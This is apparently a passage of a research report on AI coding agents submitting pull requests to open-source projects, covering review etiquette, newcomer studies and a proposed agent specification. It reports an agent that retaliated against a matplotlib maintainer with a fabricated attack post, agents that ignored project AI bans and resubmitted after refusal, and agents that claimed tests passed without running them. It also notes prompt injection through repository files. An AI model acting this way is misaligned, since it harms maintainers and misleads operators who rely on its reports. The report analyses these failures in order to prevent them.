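Splitting a change creates more pull requests, so the agent should submit them one at a time and limit how many it has open. The evidence for a limit is again testimony, along with GitHub's decision to let maintainers set a cap. Popescu and colleagues cite one developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 of their own in three years. But a cap on each person would stop only part of the slop, because the 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had only one.

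Because GitHub's cap applies to each repository separately, the operator has to set the overall limit. A sensible limit depends on how many reviews the operator has time to answer. Someone who can answer two a day shouldn't let an agent open twenty pull requests, even in twenty different projects.

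## How should an agent respond to review and refusal?

After an agent submits a pull request, a maintainer may ask what the change is for, request a different solution, not reply for a month, or close the pull request. Research on human contributors shows fairly well what determines the outcome. There is less evidence on agents, and much of it is about people reviewing their own agents' work.

### How people settle a contested change

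Most pull requests get little discussion, so Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Let's Talk About It*, selected 20 pull requests with at least nine comments each, from 20 GitHub projects. They read all 423 comments and also used interviews with 47 GitHub users. Because they chose the sample to include roughly equal numbers of accepted (9) and refused (11) pull requests, it can't show how often ordinary pull requests succeed.

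Maintainers often doubted that the project should solve the problem at all. In seven of the 20 discussions, they asked for a use case or a test case, and in four of those they wouldn't continue until they had one. Contributors who replied with code examples, or pointed to another project that needed the change, tended to succeed. One contributor couldn't think of a real use case and closed the pull request. Maintainers refused eight of the ten changes whose purpose they had questioned.

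Contributors had more room to negotiate when reviewers objected to the solution. Some contributors adopted the reviewer's suggestion, and some explained why it wouldn't work. One tried a suggestion, couldn't implement it and left the code as it was.

In seven of the discussions, maintainers disagreed with each other, and junior maintainers often deferred to the project's owner. An agent that rewrites its patch after every comment could implement one maintainer's preference and then undo it for another. When reviewers disagree, the agent should wait for them to decide or ask which version they want.

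Other developers sometimes joined in to support a change, often with just "+1". Tsay and colleagues concluded that this pressure didn't make acceptance more likely, although maintainers accepted 7 of the 11 pull requests with outside pressure and only 2 of the other 9. In so small a sample, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some interviewees complained that a stream of "+1" comments made it hard to have a productive conversation, and an operator with several agents could produce such a stream with almost no effort.

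In 4 of the 11 refused cases, the contributor still got what the change was meant to achieve, usually because the maintainers wrote their own solution. One contributor submitted a malformed pull request and let a maintainer make the fix instead of resubmitting it.

Many reviews end because the contributor stops responding. *On Wasted Contributions* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) found 4,450 abandoned pull requests among 265,325 from ten popular GitHub projects. Pull requests were more likely to be abandoned when the change was complex, the contributor was inexperienced or the review was long. The researchers read a random sample of 354 abandoned pull requests to find out why they were abandoned. The most frequent reasons were obstacles on the contributor's side, followed by hurdles that maintainers had created during the review.

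An agent doesn't get tired during a long review, but its operator may lose interest or stop paying for the agent. If that happens, the agent or operator should say that nobody will continue the work, so that someone else can take it over.

### What happens when agents' work is reviewed

*On Autopilot?* compared three groups of pull requests from the same popular repositories: those opened by an agent's own account, those a person submitted with an agent's help, and those with no recorded agent. It also sorted the people by whether they had written any of the project's existing code. The table covers only merged pull requests, and its percentages come from the study's counts.

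| Submitted by | Average comments | Average reviews | No feedback from anyone else | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2% | 2.4 days |
| Person with an agent, no earlier code | 0.18 | 0.15 | 87% | 0.2 days |
| Person with an agent, top half of code owners | 0.68 | 0.62 | 61% | 1.0 days |
| Person without an agent, no earlier code | 2.99 | 5.52 | 23% | 3.7 days |
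| Person without an agent, top half of code owners | 2.58 | 4.98 | 15% | 2.3 days |

Many of these people probably weren't strangers, since it would be surprising if maintainers examined strangers' AI-assisted work less than anyone else's. *On Autopilot?* measured ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request, so someone who joined the team later would count as having no earlier code, yet could merge their own work within hours without asking anybody.

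The high figures for agents' own accounts may also be misleading. When Copilot opens a pull request, the person who gave it the task isn't the recorded author, so that person's instructions count as outside feedback. A Claude Code user would type the same instructions privately.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that the submitter's relationship to the project varies by agent. In a sample of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, the submitter was an owner, member or collaborator of the project for 51 percent of comments on Cursor's pull requests, 43 percent for Claude Code, 38 percent for Codex and 1 percent for Copilot. Farrag left out comments addressed to the agent by name, such as those beginning "@copilot", because they steer the agent instead of reviewing its work.

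Neither study measured who wrote the replies. When a person's account answers a reviewer, the words may be that person's or a model's.

Reviewers' requests are fairly ordinary. Farrag cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann that sorted review comments on agents' work into twelve themes. The most common was whether the code worked correctly, followed by refactoring, documentation and style. In Watanabe and colleagues' study of Claude Code, 54.9 percent of the merged pull requests needed no revision. The rest mostly needed bug fixes, documentation or changes to meet the project's standards.

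Reviewers also point to code that the contributor hasn't touched. In one pull request to Phoenix, a tool for evaluating AI applications, an agent changed the documentation for a function. A reviewer replied that a different version of the function, defined in another file, was the more common choice. Farrag found that 6.5 percent of comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the program that detected these references missed many of them. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, but Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and humans' pull requests.

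When a reviewer's comment names code outside the patch, an agent can't answer it properly by reading only the comment and the patch. It should open that code and see how the rest of the project uses it before deciding what to change.

### Pasted replies

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) describes a type of contributor he calls the "Promptsplainer". When a maintainer points out a flaw, this person pastes the review comment into a model and pastes its answer back without investigating the code. De Icaza writes that even an occasional encounter can fill a maintainer with rage.

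In this exchange, the maintainer is instructing a model through someone who pastes its answers and adds nothing. If the model has misunderstood the code, that person won't notice, and the maintainer has more to check with each new answer.

In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) reports on a discussion of more than two hours among fifteen maintainers at EuroPython 2026, who talked less about the time reviews take than about losing contact with people. A contributor with an agent can feel self-sufficient and keep submitting work while the maintainer tries to reach "someone who isn't listening". Maintainers also sometimes mistake a person's work for AI output. One told a contributor that their work looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it themselves the night before.

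De Icaza is nevertheless grateful for most AI-assisted contributions. He reports that over the past year, AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong" or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Users who once sent him bug reports now send detailed patches. This is one maintainer's experience, and he gives no figures, but AutoGPT's maintainers also reported that pull requests now almost always work. De Icaza still finds that agents tend to take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the whole library.

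One maintainer now has Claude and ChatGPT review each patch before he reads it line by line, and uses their findings to advise the contributor. A review comment may therefore come partly from a model. If the contributor's agent obeys every comment automatically, the two sides' models can redesign a library while each human assumes the other is checking the changes. The agent should check a reviewer's claim against the code before acting on it, whether the claim came from a person or a model.

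Better models will probably make the AI replies that operators paste more accurate, but that won't help maintainers who review newcomers' work to train them. If a project forbids AI-written comments, the agent can still run the tests and find the relevant code, but its operator has to understand the result and write the reply.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The best-known case of an agent reacting badly to refusal is MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. On 10 February 2026, the agent used its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun (2026), to open a pull request to matplotlib that replaced some calls to an array function with a slightly faster alternative. Shambaugh closed it, as matplotlib's AI policy required. He had spent longer writing up the issue for a beginner than he would have spent making the change himself.

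The agent published a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It also replied to the closure with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). According to Shambaugh, the agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition, and presented invented details as facts. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

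The public record and the operator's anonymous statement support different parts of the story:

| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The account attacked Shambaugh after he closed its pull request | The pull request and the blog post | Established |
| Software was running the account | 59 hours of continuous activity, and long posts in quick succession | Very likely |
| Nobody told the agent to write the attack | The operator's statement, partly supported by the timing | Likely but unverified |
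| The agent's personality file led to the attack | The file's wording fits the behaviour | Plausible but untested |
| The agent wrote the most combative lines of that file itself | It could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when some lines appeared | Unknown |

The activity record is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who directed the attack. Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into the 59-hour stretch. The operator could have sent the agent a message during those eight hours, and nobody outside has the logs that would show whether this happened.

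The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up, but admitted usually answering the agent's reports of comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the complaints began, the operator's only correction was "you should act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent then kept running for six days. The agent's personality file included "Don't stand down" and instructions to push back against humans who tried to intimidate it.

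Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are the personal judgments of the attack's target. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry is more cautious and records only that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

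The agent's own statements don't settle the matter. In a later comment, it wrote that it had received no guidance against wasting effort on arguments with maintainers until after the incident. It also seemed to say there that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment, and a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour without having any record of the cause.

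It is uncertain whether a person directed the attack, but in either case the agent could publish to the open internet without a person approving the text. A harness that let it post only in the pull request, and required approval for anything about a named person, would have blocked an unprompted attack and left a record of who approved a directed one.

### Answering, revising and stopping

The agent should answer the question the reviewer asked. Suppose a reviewer of the "60 minutes" fix asks whether it changes what the library prints for 86,400 seconds. The agent should run the code with that input, then reply that the library still prints "24 hours" because a separate comparison with the same fault handles days, and ask whether to fix that comparison in this pull request or another. Thanking the reviewer, summarising the patch and attaching a rewritten function would not answer the question.

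Days after the session that produced a patch has ended, a reviewer may ask why the agent chose a particular approach. Unless the harness saved the reasons, the model can only construct a plausible one. The honest reply is to say that there is no record of the reason, then report what the agent can check now, such as whether a simpler approach passes the tests.

Only the operator can answer other questions, such as whether anybody uses the feature. De Icaza values pull requests because each one represents "a real pain point caught in the wild". That isn't true of pull requests from an agent that scans repositories for things to fix. If a maintainer asks for a use case and the operator doesn't have one, the agent should say so, even though the pull request will probably fail. An invented use case could lead the project to maintain code that nobody needs.

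When a reviewer requests a change, the agent should either make it or explain once why it disagrees. Turzo and colleagues found that contributors who kept revising usually had their changes accepted. In the study by Tsay and colleagues, contributors sometimes declined suggestions for good technical reasons. No study tests the limit of one explanation, but repeating an argument takes more of the maintainer's time without adding information. If the maintainer still wants the change, the agent should make it or offer to withdraw. A new fact, such as a test that fails with the reviewer's version, justifies another comment.

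An agent should be patient when maintainers don't reply. The contributors in Tsay and colleagues' sample waited between 18 days and two months before asking about the status of their work. To match this practice, an agent would ask one short question after several weeks rather than send scheduled daily reminders.

Once a maintainer refuses the change, the agent should stop. It shouldn't reopen the pull request, submit the same patch under another title or look for supporters. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents won't reliably stop on their own, since most of those tested kept banned work even after feedback. The harness may have to enforce the refusal, for instance by blocking new submissions to that project until the operator has read it.

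The agent should report every refusal to its operator, quoting the maintainer exactly and listing any other open pull requests the same objection would affect. It should also pass on any request to speak to a human, and send nothing more until the operator responds. Reporting is useless if the operator just tells the agent to decide for itself, as MJ Rathbun's operator usually did.

### When may an agent contest a decision?

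An agent may reasonably point out a factual mistake. For example, a maintainer might close a pull request as a duplicate of one that fixes a different bug, or an automated check might fail because a server was down. The agent can post one comment in the same thread with the evidence, such as an input that still gives the wrong result, so the maintainer can reconsider without trusting the agent's judgment. If the maintainer still refuses, the agent should stop there.

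An agent shouldn't contest maintainers' decisions about what they want for the project. They choose which features to support and whom to train, and they have to look after whatever they merge. MJ Rathbun had no factual mistake to correct, because matplotlib did have the policy Shambaugh applied. Winning the argument about AI wouldn't have helped either. Shambaugh reports that the maintainers later decided the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having.

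A project can also apply its AI policy to the wrong person, as in the EuroPython maintainers' story. Someone who wrote their own code has good reason to say so, but they have to say it themselves, because the maintainer has reason to doubt an agent's assurance that a human did the work.

An operator who thinks the policy itself is wrong can argue against it under their own name, wherever the project discusses its rules. After Godot refused a small fix from de Icaza because he had disclosed his use of AI, he wrote an essay arguing that the policy penalises honest contributors, though he acknowledged why Godot's volunteers wanted protection. His team has another 60 to 80 improvements to Godot and can keep them in its own copy of the code, which AI has made easy to maintain. Open-source licences allow this, so an operator whose change is refused can still use it without the maintainers' agreement.

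## How far does the comparison with human newcomers hold?

Much of the advice for human newcomers also suits agents, because both lack the same knowledge and maintainers reject their work for many of the same reasons. A maintainer can use a correct, focused fix with a test whether a person or an agent wrote it.

That argument covers a single pull request. Much of the research on newcomers, including the work on Freenet's joining scripts and Fred's 21-month campaign for a Python module, is about relationships that both sides put effort into. The comparison is weaker there, because a maintainer may never deal with the same agent again, or may deal with hundreds of them at once.

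### What maintainers get for teaching

*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains why Zig's maintainers review a newcomer's first pull request with that person's future work in mind. Cro, who looks after the community at the Zig Software Foundation, calls contributing "an iterated game" in which most of a contributor's value comes from later contributions. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards", so a newcomer whose first pull request is clumsy can still be worth helping.

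As a made-up example, suppose that helping a newcomer through a first pull request takes a maintainer three hours more than the fix saves. If one newcomer in twenty stays and later saves the project 100 hours, the average is five hours saved per newcomer, which more than makes up for the three lost. If nobody stays, the maintainer loses three hours every time. An agent's pull request can still be worth merging, but it has to save at least as much time as its own review takes.

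An agent that starts each session afresh can't supply the later rounds unless somebody stores the lesson for it. One respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey described doing this by updating the agent's instruction file after any comment that meaningfully changed the code. Later agents can then benefit, including those that strangers run. But the team has to write and maintain the file, and in return it gets better-informed agents rather than a colleague who can review other people's work or take over a module.

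The operator could learn instead. Someone who reads the review, works out why the maintainer objected and remembers it next time is an apprentice in the ordinary sense, even if an agent types the code. It is uncertain how often this happens. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomised study in which developers learning an unfamiliar Python library scored lower afterwards on comprehension and debugging if they had AI assistance. The study shows that finishing a task with AI can leave a person knowing less about the code, but it didn't involve code review, so it doesn't show whether operators learn from maintainers' comments.

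Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source query engine Apache DataFusion, is more pessimistic. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) reports that review comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. Lamb learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn much either. Lamb also thinks people now have less need to learn through open source, because AI tools teach faster than overworked maintainers can. If that's right, the bargain is weaker for both newcomers and maintainers.

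Some reviewers already do less mentoring when the work is AI-authored. Rahman and colleagues received 195 usable answers about communication, 54 of which described a more direct or less mentoring tone with such work. One respondent wrote that "AI reviews are purely transactional."

### Apprentices or one-time helpers?

Most outsiders never became apprentices. In *More Common Than You Think*, Pinto, Steinmacher and Gerosa examined 275 popular GitHub projects, which they selected in 2015. Casual contributors, defined as people with a single commit in a project, made up almost half of all contributors and wrote under 2 percent of the commits. A more recent newsletter analysis, *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, reports that the most common outcome is one merged pull request and never another.

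Casual contributions were often substantial. Pinto and colleagues read a random sample of 384 and classified 30 percent as bug fixes, 29 percent as documentation and 19 percent as new features. About 23 percent of all casual contributions changed only one line, but even a one-line change could require a close understanding of the surrounding code. For example, one contributor sped up a program by rewriting one line of a 595-line file.

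The researchers also surveyed 197 casual contributors and 64 maintainers. Ninety of the contributors said they had fixed something that bothered them or blocked their work, and 96 said they had no time for a larger role. Maintainers mostly welcomed the help. Sixteen liked having small problems solved quickly, and 13 valued fixes for bugs that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Twelve complained about the time reviews took, and ten saw no notable problems.

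An agent's forgetfulness alone therefore doesn't make its help unwelcome. If an operator hits a bug at work and has an agent fix it, the fix closely resembles a casual contribution. Fixes from an agent that scans repositories resemble one less, because the agent may fix faults that have never affected anyone. Only 28 of the 116 bug fixes in the sample had a linked issue, so many casual contributors may have been reporting a real problem as well as fixing it.

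Casual contributors were also limited by how many bugs they ran into, whereas an operator can have an agent contribute to any number of projects. Pinto and colleagues did their study before coding agents existed, and counted only people whose work maintainers had accepted. The goodwill they found may not extend to everyone who sends a single pull request now.

### When a pull request stops being evidence of commitment

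Maintainers can't observe a stranger's commitment, so they have to infer it from visible behaviour. According to signalling theory, which Rahman and colleagues use to interpret their survey, a behaviour is good evidence of a hidden quality if copying it takes too much effort for people without that quality. Preparing a pull request used to meet that condition, because the author had to learn the code, the language and the project's process.

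Suppose 30 percent of the people who might contribute to a project are committed to it. If 90 percent of them manage to submit a tidy pull request and only 10 percent of the others do, a maintainer who receives one can be 79 percent sure that its author is committed. Now suppose agents let 80 percent of the uncommitted people submit one too. A tidy pull request then raises the probability that its author is committed only from 30 to 33 percent.

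*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the DataFusion project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, and several sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days. Lamb had always felt that maintainers should review the work of anyone who made the effort to contribute, and found it "deeply demotivating" to be unable to keep doing so.

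The maintainers changed how they handle pull requests:

| Change | Problem it addresses | Result Lamb reports |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders may have three open pull requests, not counting drafts | Accounts submitting many at once | Contributors have to choose which matter most |
| Maintainers decline work from fully autonomous agents | No meaningful human oversight | None given |
| Maintainers close prolific authors' pull requests if comments go unanswered or get unedited agent replies | Reviewers' time going to people who invest little | None given |
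| Tests run in the contributor's own copy of the project | Test jobs waiting more than seven hours to start | Tests on the main project take minutes again |
| Lamb requests changes more often, even after someone has approved the work | Plausible code that another agent has approved | One change shrank from over 1,200 lines to 191 |

Lamb has also reversed the order of review. New contributors used to get priority, because the project needed people to write code and helping them was an investment. Now Lamb starts with work from people who use the software, then turns to work from past contributors, work that other contributors have approved, and work from established GitHub accounts. Lamb admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for genuine newcomers, but trusts that motivated ones will find a way.

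This is one maintainer's account. Lamb has no direct record that most of the new work came from short prompts, but infers it from the pace and the replies. Lamb acknowledges that people, too, write code that solves the wrong problem. The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December, so the changes have made the influx easier to manage but have not stopped it.

### Could good manners make things worse?

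An agent that copies good newcomers could weaken the evidence maintainers still have for judging pull requests. Rahman and colleagues asked which signals made a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible. 82.4 percent of respondents rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2 percent said the same of testing evidence. Far fewer gave that rating to an active GitHub profile (23.4 percent) or a stated intention to keep contributing (21.3 percent).

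Rahman and colleagues suggest that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change. But a capable agent can supply that understanding, answering politely, running the right test and revising the code while its operator reads none of it. If agents do this routinely, maintainers will have good reason to give such behaviour less weight. Human newcomers without a track record will be hurt most, since careful behaviour was the main evidence they could offer. Lamb's preference for earlier contributors and established accounts is already a step towards judging contributors by their track record.

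Nobody has measured whether agents' politeness has this effect. Rahman and colleagues proposed the signalling explanation after seeing their results, and recommend experiments that vary the signals directly.

An agent should still be polite and include tests. A test that reproduces the bug and a direct answer to a question both save the maintainer work, whoever wrote them. A promise to become a regular contributor is useful only as evidence about a person, so an agent shouldn't make one. It also shouldn't imply that its operator has studied the code if the operator hasn't.

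### Is the newcomer the agent or its operator?

If the operator is the newcomer, the agent is a tool, and the operator has to disclose how much of the work the agent did and what they checked. The operator's reputation stays with them when they switch models, and a careless pull request counts against them.

Most reviewers seem to want a human to be accountable for code written with AI. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known human would maintain AI-authored code before they reviewed it. Respondents in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also generally held human contributors responsible for AI-assisted code.

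However, a reputation that contributors earned through their own work can mislead maintainers once they start submitting an agent's work without reading it. Lamb gives earlier contributors priority because past dealings are a reason to trust their work and their willingness to revise it. Those dealings are weaker evidence if an agent now does both the work and the revisions. Disclosure therefore matters for established contributors as well as strangers.

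If the agent itself is the newcomer, maintainers need to know which model and harness it runs on and who can change them. Its reputation would apply only to that configuration, so a good record would go out of date when the operator switched models or rewrote the instructions. Vercel can keep track of its own configuration, but a maintainer can't keep track of a stranger's, because the account name can stay the same while everything behind it changes. Banning the account may also achieve little if the operator opens another.

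Public records are too incomplete to support a reputation for agents. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 308,354 commits in widely used packages and found a recognised mark of AI use on 4.13 percent. In a separate sample of 15 projects with many contributors, the share was 1.05 percent. An unmarked commit may be entirely human or may have involved an agent that nobody disclosed, so these figures don't measure how much AI the projects use, and a maintainer can't reconstruct an agent's record from the project's history.

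The comparison is most useful when it separates knowledge from responsibility. The agent resembles a newcomer in what it knows, because it may need to read the project's rules in every session even if its operator has belonged to the project for years. The operator has to take responsibility, because somebody must be able to explain the change, maintain it and bear the consequences if it goes wrong. When an agent works alone for an anonymous operator, as MJ Rathbun did, nobody visibly takes responsibility, and a maintainer can reasonably refuse the work for that reason even if the code is good.

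### Do agents drive human newcomers away?

The remaining difference between agents and human newcomers is their number. Agents could take the simple tasks that newcomers start with, or use up the attention that newcomers need. Two studies measured what happened to newcomers after projects adopted agents, and their main findings seem to conflict. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) found that newcomers' share of participation fell. *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that agents crowd newcomers out.

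| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 11,097 repositories, January 2023 to May 2026 | 1,888 adopting projects, of which 603 are in the main analysis, with matched projects that didn't adopt |
| Method | Difference-in-differences with the Sun–Abraham estimator | Difference-in-differences with several estimators |
| Newcomer measures | Share of participation | Number arriving, onboarding and retention |
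| Result for newcomers | Share down 3.7 percentage points | No significant decline in arrivals; onboarding and retention unchanged |
| Other results | Number of human contributors unchanged; review depth up 5.3 percent | Code modestly more complex |

Both studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted an agent with the change over the same period in projects that didn't. The method assumes the two groups would have followed parallel trends without adoption. Xu and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 603 adopters with a genuine period before adoption, which gives them a baseline for each project.

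The projects that Zhang and colleagues studied adopted agents at different times. An ordinary regression would partly use early adopters as the baseline for later ones, which distorts the result if the effect changes over time. The Sun–Abraham estimator avoids this by estimating the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted agents at the same time, then averaging the results.

The two findings are compatible, because newcomers' share can fall while the number of their contributions stays the same. Suppose newcomers send 20 of a project's 100 pull requests each month. If agents add 23 more, the newcomers' share drops by 3.7 points, from 20 percent to 16.3 percent, even though newcomers still send 20. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results this way and conclude that agents are diluting human participation without displacing it. This interpretation requires the total to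 include agents' work. If the share were of human activity alone, a fall would mean that newcomers were doing less relative to other people.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether agents might discourage beginners by making code harder to follow. After projects adopted agents, their Python functions became about 11 percent more complex by one measure of this difficulty, but newcomer participation didn't decline in the projects where complexity rose. The number of good first issues didn't fall either, though the researchers treat that result as only correlational. Their estimates of the change in newcomer arrivals ranged from a small increase to a slight, statistically insignificant decrease, so a small loss remains possible.

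Together, the studies suggest that established projects did not lose a detectable number of newcomers after adopting agents, although newcomers made up a smaller share of the activity. This is good evidence that a project does not drive beginners away simply by using an agent itself, but much weaker evidence about the effect of outsiders' agents. Xu and colleagues dated adoption from a project's first commit of an agent configuration file, which its own developers decide to add. A project without such a file might serve as one of the controls, yet it can still receive hundreds of agent-written pull requests. If outside agents discouraged newcomers equally in adopting and control projects, the comparison would show no effect.

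The studies may also count people as newcomers who aren't trying to learn the project. DataFusion's newcomers, counted by new accounts, more than tripled in 2026, but Lamb believes that most of the new pull requests came from people who had put in little effort. The number of people trying to learn a project could therefore fall even if the number of arrivals holds steady. Zhang and colleagues' data also ends in May 2026, and Xu and colleagues published in early July, so neither study covers DataFusion's autumn surge or the period after Lamb stopped giving new contributors priority.

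## What should a specification for a contributing agent say?

The specification below combines evidence on human newcomers, project rules and agents' failures into requirements for an agent that sends changes to projects it doesn't belong to. No project has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The requirements

| Requirement | Finding behind it | Observable behaviour | Pass condition | Responsible |
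|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Yang and colleagues' agents opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 unaided runs | Opens the contribution guide, AI policy, template and agent instruction file | All appear in the trajectory before the first edit | Harness |
| Obey bans | None of their unaided agents declined banned work | Quotes the ban to the operator | Nothing reaches the project | Model and harness, with a block by the project |
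| Check that the change is wanted | 142 of 334 explained agent rejections were duplicates | Searches issues and pull requests before coding and before submitting | No existing work covers the change, and nobody else has the issue | Model |
| Keep to one concern | Newcomers' small additions did better in seven of eight datasets | Leaves unrelated code alone | Every changed line serves the stated purpose | Model |
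| Limit open pull requests | One account sent DataFusion 12 in under three hours | Waits for reviews to finish before sending more | The total across all projects stays within the operator's limit | Operator sets it, harness counts |
| Run the required checks | Some agents wrote that tests passed without running them | Runs the checks and reports failures too | Every reported result matches the command log | Model, with the harness's log |
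| Disclose truthfully | Two agents signed their work as Claude | States AI use where the project asks for it | The model's name and the extent of use are both accurate | Harness for the name, operator for the extent |
| Leave reserved steps to humans | Unaided agents did so in 0 of 37 runs | Pauses and tells the operator what to do | A human took each reserved step | Harness and operator |
| Answer reviewers honestly | Maintainers report pasted replies that nobody checked against the code | Answers the question, revises, or admits not knowing | Each factual claim matches the code or a log | Model and operator |
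| Stop after a refusal | Agents kept banned work in 104 of 117 runs after feedback | Reports the refusal to the operator | No resubmission, and no posts about the maintainer | Harness |
| Refuse unrelated commands | Scientific Python warns that anything an agent reads can carry instructions | Ignores the command and reports it | No secret leaves the machine, and no other project changes | Model and harness |

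The evidence is strongest for the first two requirements, because researchers observed those failures directly in experiments. It is weakest for the requirement to keep to one concern, which rests mainly on testimony. A human also has to judge whether that requirement is met, whereas a program can compare a claimed test result with a log.

### The procedure and its permitted outcomes

The agent should find out whether it may contribute before it writes any code, so that its operator learns of any ban before paying for a patch the project won't accept. Saving that money is the reason to check first, because quoting a ban at the start didn't make the agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment much more likely to refuse.

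1. Find the rules. Read the versions now on the project's default branch, and follow their links. The agent may continue with a list of rules and their locations, or ask the operator for a document it can't open.
2. Decide whether the project allows the contribution. The agent may continue, prepare a patch for the operator's private use, or not contribute. If the project has no AI policy, its ordinary rules apply, and the agent should still disclose.
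3. Check that the change is wanted. The agent may continue, have the operator ask the maintainers, offer a bug report in place of code, or not contribute because somebody has already fixed the problem. One of Scientific Python's model policies requires a link to a discussion where a maintainer agreed to the change.
4. Scope it. The agent may continue, split the change, or drop it if a maintainer could write the fix faster than they could review it.
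5. Verify it. The agent may continue with the results, repair the patch, or report which checks it couldn't run and let the operator decide whether the project would accept that.
6. Disclose truthfully. The agent may complete the disclosure, or ask the operator for facts it doesn't have, such as whether anyone has read the code.
7. Hand over reserved steps. The operator takes the step, or the contribution waits. If nobody is available, the agent doesn't contribute.
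8. Respond to review. The agent may answer, revise, disagree once with evidence, pass the question to the operator, or withdraw.
9. Stop. The work ends when maintainers merge or refuse the change, when the operator withdraws it, or when the operator posts a notice that nobody will continue.

"Do not contribute" is a successful result at steps 2, 3, 4 and 7. Yang and colleagues argue that model developers should train agents to treat both this result and handing work back to a human as successes. Stopping counts as a success only if the agent gives its reason, such as the clause that bans AI or a link to the existing fix. Otherwise, an agent that failed to fix a difficult bug could succeed by giving up.

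### The operator says submit and the project says no

An operator might tell an agent to fix a bug and open a pull request in a project that bans AI contributions. Published guidelines for model behaviour only partly settle whether the agent should follow the operator's instruction or the project's ban.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Text that arrives through a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to it. On a literal reading, a ban that the agent reads in CONTRIBUTING.md is only information, and the operator's request takes precedence. If the operator adds "follow the project's contribution rules", that instruction delegates authority to the file, and the ban takes precedence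 instead.

The harness can also accidentally change whether a ban has authority. Under the same ranking, plain text inside a user's message has the user's authority. If a harness pastes AGENTS.md into that message, a ban in the file could count as the operator's own instruction, but the same ban would have no authority if the agent read it in a guide it had opened.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version adds a default on following relevant social norms. A project's ban on AI is plausibly such a norm. But in the 2025 version, users could explicitly override many defaults. If that is still true of the new version, an agent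 would follow the ban when its operator hasn't considered it, but ignore the ban when the operator writes "submit it anyway".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An operator who knowingly overrides a ban would be a good difficult case to add. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so even a clear rule might not change behaviour soon.

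A specification could reasonably put the operator first, because the operator answers for the result and may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a maintainer privately invited the patch. An agent that obeyed every rule it found in a file would also be easy to manipulate.

The case for putting the project's rules first is that an operator can't give an agent permission to use something that belongs to someone else, so those rules apply no matter who sent the agent. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* describes its rules as banning agents that act "in our digital spaces without human approval".

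Both arguments are partly right, because the operator decides what happens to their own copy of the code and the maintainers decide what enters the project. The agent should therefore write the patch if the operator wants it, report the ban, and refuse to open the pull request. An operator with a private invitation can open it personally and mention the invitation, which takes a minute. An operator who is determined to ignore the ban still can, but they will have to open the pull request without the agent.

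### The project's own sources conflict

When two documents disagree about whether the agent may do something, the agent should follow the stricter one. If it is wrong to do so, the operator has to write a description or a few lines of code by hand, whereas wrongly following the more lenient one can get the operator banned and takes up a maintainer's time. If the strict reading would rule out the contribution altogether and the lenient one is plausible, the operator should ask the maintainers.

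Choosing the stricter rule doesn't resolve conflicts over form, such as when two files require different formatting tools. In those cases, the agent should follow the more recent rule.

When a project's practice contradicts its contribution guide, the agent should check whether the guide explains the difference before looking at recently merged work. For example, llama.cpp's guide, *Contributors*, includes a convention for declaring data structures and a note that existing code doesn't follow it yet but new code should, so an agent that copied the surrounding code would break the rule.

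### A repository file tries to misuse the agent

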